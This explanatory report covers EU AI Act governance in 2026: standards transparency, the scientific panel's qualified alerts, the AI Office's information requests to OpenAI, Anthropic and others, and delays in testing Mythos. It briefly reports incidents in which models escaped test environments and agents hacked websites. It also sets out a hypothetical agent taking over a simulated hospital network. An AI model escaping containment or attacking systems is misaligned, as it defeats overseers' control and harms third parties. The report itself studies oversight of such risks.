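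JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews a newsletter for outsiders, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published on the European Trade Union Confederation's website. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. These efforts make the work easier to follow and join, but they do not let an outsider find out afterwards who argued for what.

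The Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In April 2026, she acknowledged the steps to include more people but found that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission does not have to follow her recommendations.

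Outside influence on EN 18286 is almost impossible to prove without minutes. The text changed after the enquiry. The October 2025 draft applied to organisations that provide AI systems, while the final version adds that it is primarily for those offering high-risk systems and drops the word "improvement" from its description of what the standard covers. Companies might have asked for both changes to limit their duties, or the drafters might only have wanted to follow the Act more closely.

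### Who may read the standards

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott Construction, a 2016 case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. But people normally have to buy them. National standards bodies fund part of their work through sales and argue that copyright protects the texts.

In March 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, in a case that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org had brought against the Commission. A researcher now has a strong argument for requesting a copy of EN 18286 from the Commission under the EU's rules on access to documents. This is slower than a free download, and it does not automatically allow the researcher to republish the text.

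Free access to standards would help small companies and anyone who wants to check whether a provider meets the standard it claims to follow. The standards bodies would need another source of income, such as higher membership fees or more public money. Higher fees would make participation harder for universities and civil society, so public money would be better.

The 2024 judgment covers finished standards. As Anjinho noted in her April letter, the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so researchers studying how a standard was written still have no clear right to those documents.

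## The EU scientific panel and the AI Office's first information requests

Harmonised standards will mostly help providers of high-risk systems. The European AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models itself. Since June 2026 it has had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, and the panel can send the Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. In August the Office used its new enforcement powers for the first time, sending questions to more than 30 companies.

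### How the Commission chose the experts

The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and Iceland, Liechtentein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply. Citizens of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60.

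The European Commission lists 49 members from these countries. Every EU country has at least one, while Liechtenstein has none. That leaves 11 seats for the rest of the world, including Britain and the United States, whose institutes and companies have done much of the testing of advanced models. The limit is less strict than it looks because it is based on nationality rather than place of work. Alessandro Abate, for example, works at Oxford but is listed as Italian.

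Most panel members are academics, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, are also members. Both know what the drafters meant by each commitment, though they may be inclined to defend their own text.

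During their term, experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare interests that others could reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations with the experts' CVs.

The rules make the panel more independent of companies than of the Commission, which appoints the members and decides who works on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre jointly provide the secretariat. Abate is also the Office's lead scientific adviser, so he could vote for an alert as a panel member and then advise the Office on how to respond. There is no sign that this has caused a problem.

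### Tasks, pay and confidentiality

The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and helps develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods. It can also help national authorities with their own enforcement. An authority that wants this help applies to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The Commission pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. Other members can claim travel expenses. Members may also prepare a qualified alert to warn about a model on their own initiative, but the rules provide no pay for this.

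Experts sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not list qualified alerts separately among the documents to publish, so the panel could send one without the public knowing.

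### How a qualified alert works

The panel can issue an alert if it suspects either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. A model might meet those conditions, for example, because it is as capable as the most advanced models even though its training used less computation than the legal threshold. The panel does not have to prove that harm has occurred or will occur, but the alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give reasons.

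If the experts need a company's internal documents, they can ask the AI Office to obtain them. The rapporteur makes the request and needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 if the panel is full. The Office again has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors can read what the company supplies, so the other 57 members may have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence behind it.

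This route is also open only to a rapporteur appointed for a task. A member who prepares an alert alone may have to rely on published research and tests of the model's public version.

An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. On the most natural reading, this means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel sends the alert through a secure online interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.

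The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to either close it or start using its powers, after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as complete only when that information arrives. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, which is odd because the Office must give reasons even for refusing a request for documents.

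### A hypothetical alert

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a model in the EU that it trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. This is slightly below the threshold of 10^25, so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk. University researchers find that an agent built on the model can take over a simulated hospital network in 12 of 20 attempts, even with the company's normal filters on. They send their records to a member of the scientific panel.

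| Invented date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The researchers send the member their instructions, settings and transcripts |
| 22 March | The member has repeated the test, with 11 successes in 20 attempts, and drafts an alert |
| 12 April | 33 members vote in favour, and the panel sends the alert |
| 16 April | The AI Office asks for the full records of the second test |
| 23 April | The Office receives them, and the two weeks begin |
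| 7 May | Deadline for the Office to act or close the alert |

The second test makes it less likely that the result came from a mistake in the university's set-up, at least if the member built her own version. The alert still has to connect a simulated hospital with a risk at EU level. The member might show that hospitals in many EU countries use the same software, or argue that the model is as capable as models the Commission already treats as posing systemic risk.

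The Office could respond by asking the company for its own test results. The Commission could also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which would subject the company to the Act's heavier duties. The Office would have to choose its response by 7 May, but the company's answer would come later.

In this example, almost ten weeks pass between the first email and the deadline, so an alert is poorly suited to an emergency. By comparison, the code of practice requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Alerts are more useful for dangers that a company has overlooked or does not consider serious.

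### The panel's work up to November 2026

The panel held its first regular meeting in the summer of 2026 and a special meeting with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen on 9 October. The experts discussed the recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models, how well people can monitor what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable ones.

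The panel's members met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel had by then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is direct evidence that outside experts took part in enforcement. The Commission does not identify which questions came from the panel rather than its own officials, so readers cannot tell how much the panel changed the requests.

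At the November meeting, members also discussed the scope of their first projects, which concern evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, manipulation and wider social risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel has not yet published any results from them. No qualified alert is public either, and the Commission's account of the meeting does not mention one. The panel probably did not issue one before the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, since the Office already knew about those companies' incidents.

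### The Advisory Forum

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel. The forum has 174 members, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026), who come from companies, start-ups, universities and civil society. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the European standards organisations.

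The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) gives the forum a broader remit than the panel, including standards and the practical difficulties of applying the AI Act. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board but cannot issue qualified alerts. It doesn't have to be independent of the industry, so a company that sells AI systems can use it to explain why a rule is hard to follow, although the company's employees could not sit on the scientific panel. The forum had held its first meeting by early July 2026, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026). None of its advice is yet known to have changed a Commission decision.

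### How a researcher outside both bodies can submit evidence

The simplest approach for a researcher with evidence about a particular model is to write to a panel member whose work is close to the subject. Members' names and CVs are public, and any member can start preparing an alert. But members don't have to take up what they receive, and confidentiality may prevent them from explaining what happened to it. The researcher should include the exact model version, the settings and the full transcripts, because the member will have to convince colleagues who have not seen the test.

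The panel can also hold thematic hearings to gather evidence from outsiders. At least three members must request a hearing, and the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise it. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing leaves a better public record than an email. The Commission does not appear to have announced one yet.

Someone with a broader concern, such as how a standard treats disabled people, would do better to approach an organisation in the Advisory Forum. Under the Act, the forum can also invite outside experts to its meetings.

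Most researchers who find a fault in a model cannot use the AI Office's own complaint channels. One exception is a researcher who also runs a product based on that model, because such businesses have a legal right to complain about the model's provider, according to Mondaq. A well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds for an information request. National authorities are less useful here, because only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

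### From informal talks to fines

The AI Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue, in which officials discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces risks. The Office held such dialogues throughout the year before its enforcement powers took effect. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them the "first tool of choice" and says that the Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

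| Step | What it involves | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Voluntary talks with the provider | Regular since 2025 |
| Information request | A formal demand for documents and answers | More than 30 companies in August, then further questions to two of them |
| Model evaluation | Tests by the Office or its experts, with compulsory access | None |
| Corrective measures | A demand to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
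| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Under the Act, the Office can evaluate a model if a company's answers are insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models without first asking the company for information, in particular after a qualified alert. It can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

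For a provider of general-purpose models with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. The 7% maximum given in some news reports applies to prohibited practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), for example, describes fines under the AI Act of up to €35 million or 7% in an article about general-purpose models. WSGR and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) both give the correct limit for providers of these models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million at 3%, but would be €1.4 billion at 7%.

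### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests in the week beginning Monday, 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported Virkkunen saying that the Commission had used its powers that week. On the same day, Borak (2026) reported that a spokesman had confirmed that the requests had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

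The Commission does not appear to have published the sending date, so the 24 August date comes from Mätzler's account. Mondaq may have used the date of a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The requests covered safety and copyright. The safety questions covered how companies secure their most capable models, use independent evaluators, and monitor a model once it is on the market. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summary.

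Sources disagree about which requests went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq writes that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in Italian in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, said that the requests went to "more than 30" companies in two main areas. His statement is the better evidence for the total. Most recipients may well have been in the copyright group, since few companies develop models with systemic risk, but the Commission has not published a breakdown.

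It also withheld the companies' names at first. On 9 October dpa reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and added that several Chinese companies had received requests too.

### Did the companies have to answer?

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Regnier also called them simple requests when explaining why he would not name the recipients. In some areas of EU law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request incorrectly but not for ignoring it. Mondaq describes such a rule for the AI systems the Office supervises.

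The AI Act is stricter for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine them, up to the usual limit, for failing to comply with an information request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that ignores a "simple" request therefore risks a fine. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. None of the August requests appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether they meet these requirements.

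The safety questions covered how companies use outside experts, which matters to independent evaluators. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate very capable models, and the code of practice adds that independent evaluators should usually take part. Virkkunen loosely described outside testing of these models as a duty under the Act. A company that has not signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough. The AI Office would have to decide whether it agrees, and its decision could affect how much work outside evaluators get.

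### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By November the companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On Friday, 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports this, based on a meeting between Virkkunen and four journalists in Lisbon. The Office asked about every such breach, whether it affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security.

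Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. At the end of July, Commission officials had told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic informed them of that month's incidents before the public heard of them. Both accounts can be true, because more cases came to light later. They suggest that the reporting duty works reasonably well for incidents a company has noticed, but that the company's monitoring must detect the others before it can report them.

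Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the Commission's questions an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in Lisbon, saying that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. This implies that the Commission had not opened a formal one.

### The long wait for Mythos

The Commission has much less experience testing advanced models than requesting information about them. UK AISI published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A month later, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos,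 Regnier did not answer directly.

The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reports that the European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic, Virkkunen and the head of the AI Office to a hearing on the model. According to Pisonero Hernández, by June Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission's technology department, access.

The EU tested Mythos only after months of delay, which The New Indian Express connects with American export control orders. An EU official acknowledged anonymously that the same thing could happen again. The test results do not appear to be public.

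Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access, which removes one cause of the delay. It can't lift an American export restriction, though, so it could still face the problem UK AISI had in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute.

The Commission also needs a secure place to run such a model, because thieves could try to steal it from the evaluators instead of the developer. In September it was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It gave no opening date.

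### Who could do the testing

The AI Office can run an evaluation with its own staff, buy technical help or appoint independent experts. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission's answers to questions about the Act. The tender shows that the Office intended to pay outsiders to help it evaluate agents, but not that a contractor has tested a model. No results from such work are known.

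The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out evaluations on its behalf. When it appoints a panel member, the Commission must check whether the evaluation could compromise that expert's current work for the panel. For instance, if it asks an expert to test a model while they are advising on whether that model poses systemic risk, the Commission may have to give the advisory task to somebody else. The Commission is not known to have made any such appointment yet.

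These experts must meet the same standard of independence as the panel. This could cause a shortage of eligible experts, because few people have the necessary skills and the code of practice encourages developers to hire them as independent evaluators. Someone whose income depends on testing models for OpenAI or Google may not be independent enough to test them for the Commission. The Office could reduce the problem by training its own evaluators, though they would take longer to become useful.

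### Lawmakers' doubts and the Commission's reply

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, argue that the Act does not cover tests like those that models escaped from in the summer of 2026, but the Commission disagrees.

According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the Commission will not apply the rules to ordinary testing, but it considers the Act applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. This interpretation would let the Office respond to an escape but not inspect the test environment in advance, when better precautions could still prevent the escape.

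The lawmakers also object that the EU abandoned its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, shares this concern and says it is unclear who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after the provider has sold it. He also notes that other EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection still apply. The AI Office's powers do little to solve the liability problem, because fines go to the public budget rather than to the website's owner.

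Benifei and Pandit think the AI Office needs far more people and technical expertise. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, which is more than the whole Office has now. More staff would help most with evaluations, because testing one advanced model takes more specialists than sending a questionnaire to 30 companies, although staff still have to check the companies' answers.

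The Commission says its rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced providers to give information to regulators. The August and November requests support the claim about information. They are weaker evidence that the rules are fit for purpose, because the Office has not yet used its powers to evaluate a model or order a company to change one, and Regnier declined to describe what the companies had disclosed.

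The EU official who spoke anonymously also admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. The Commission did fine Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition in digital markets. But withdrawing a leading AI model would be a harder decision, because European businesses that had built products on the model would lose access to it.
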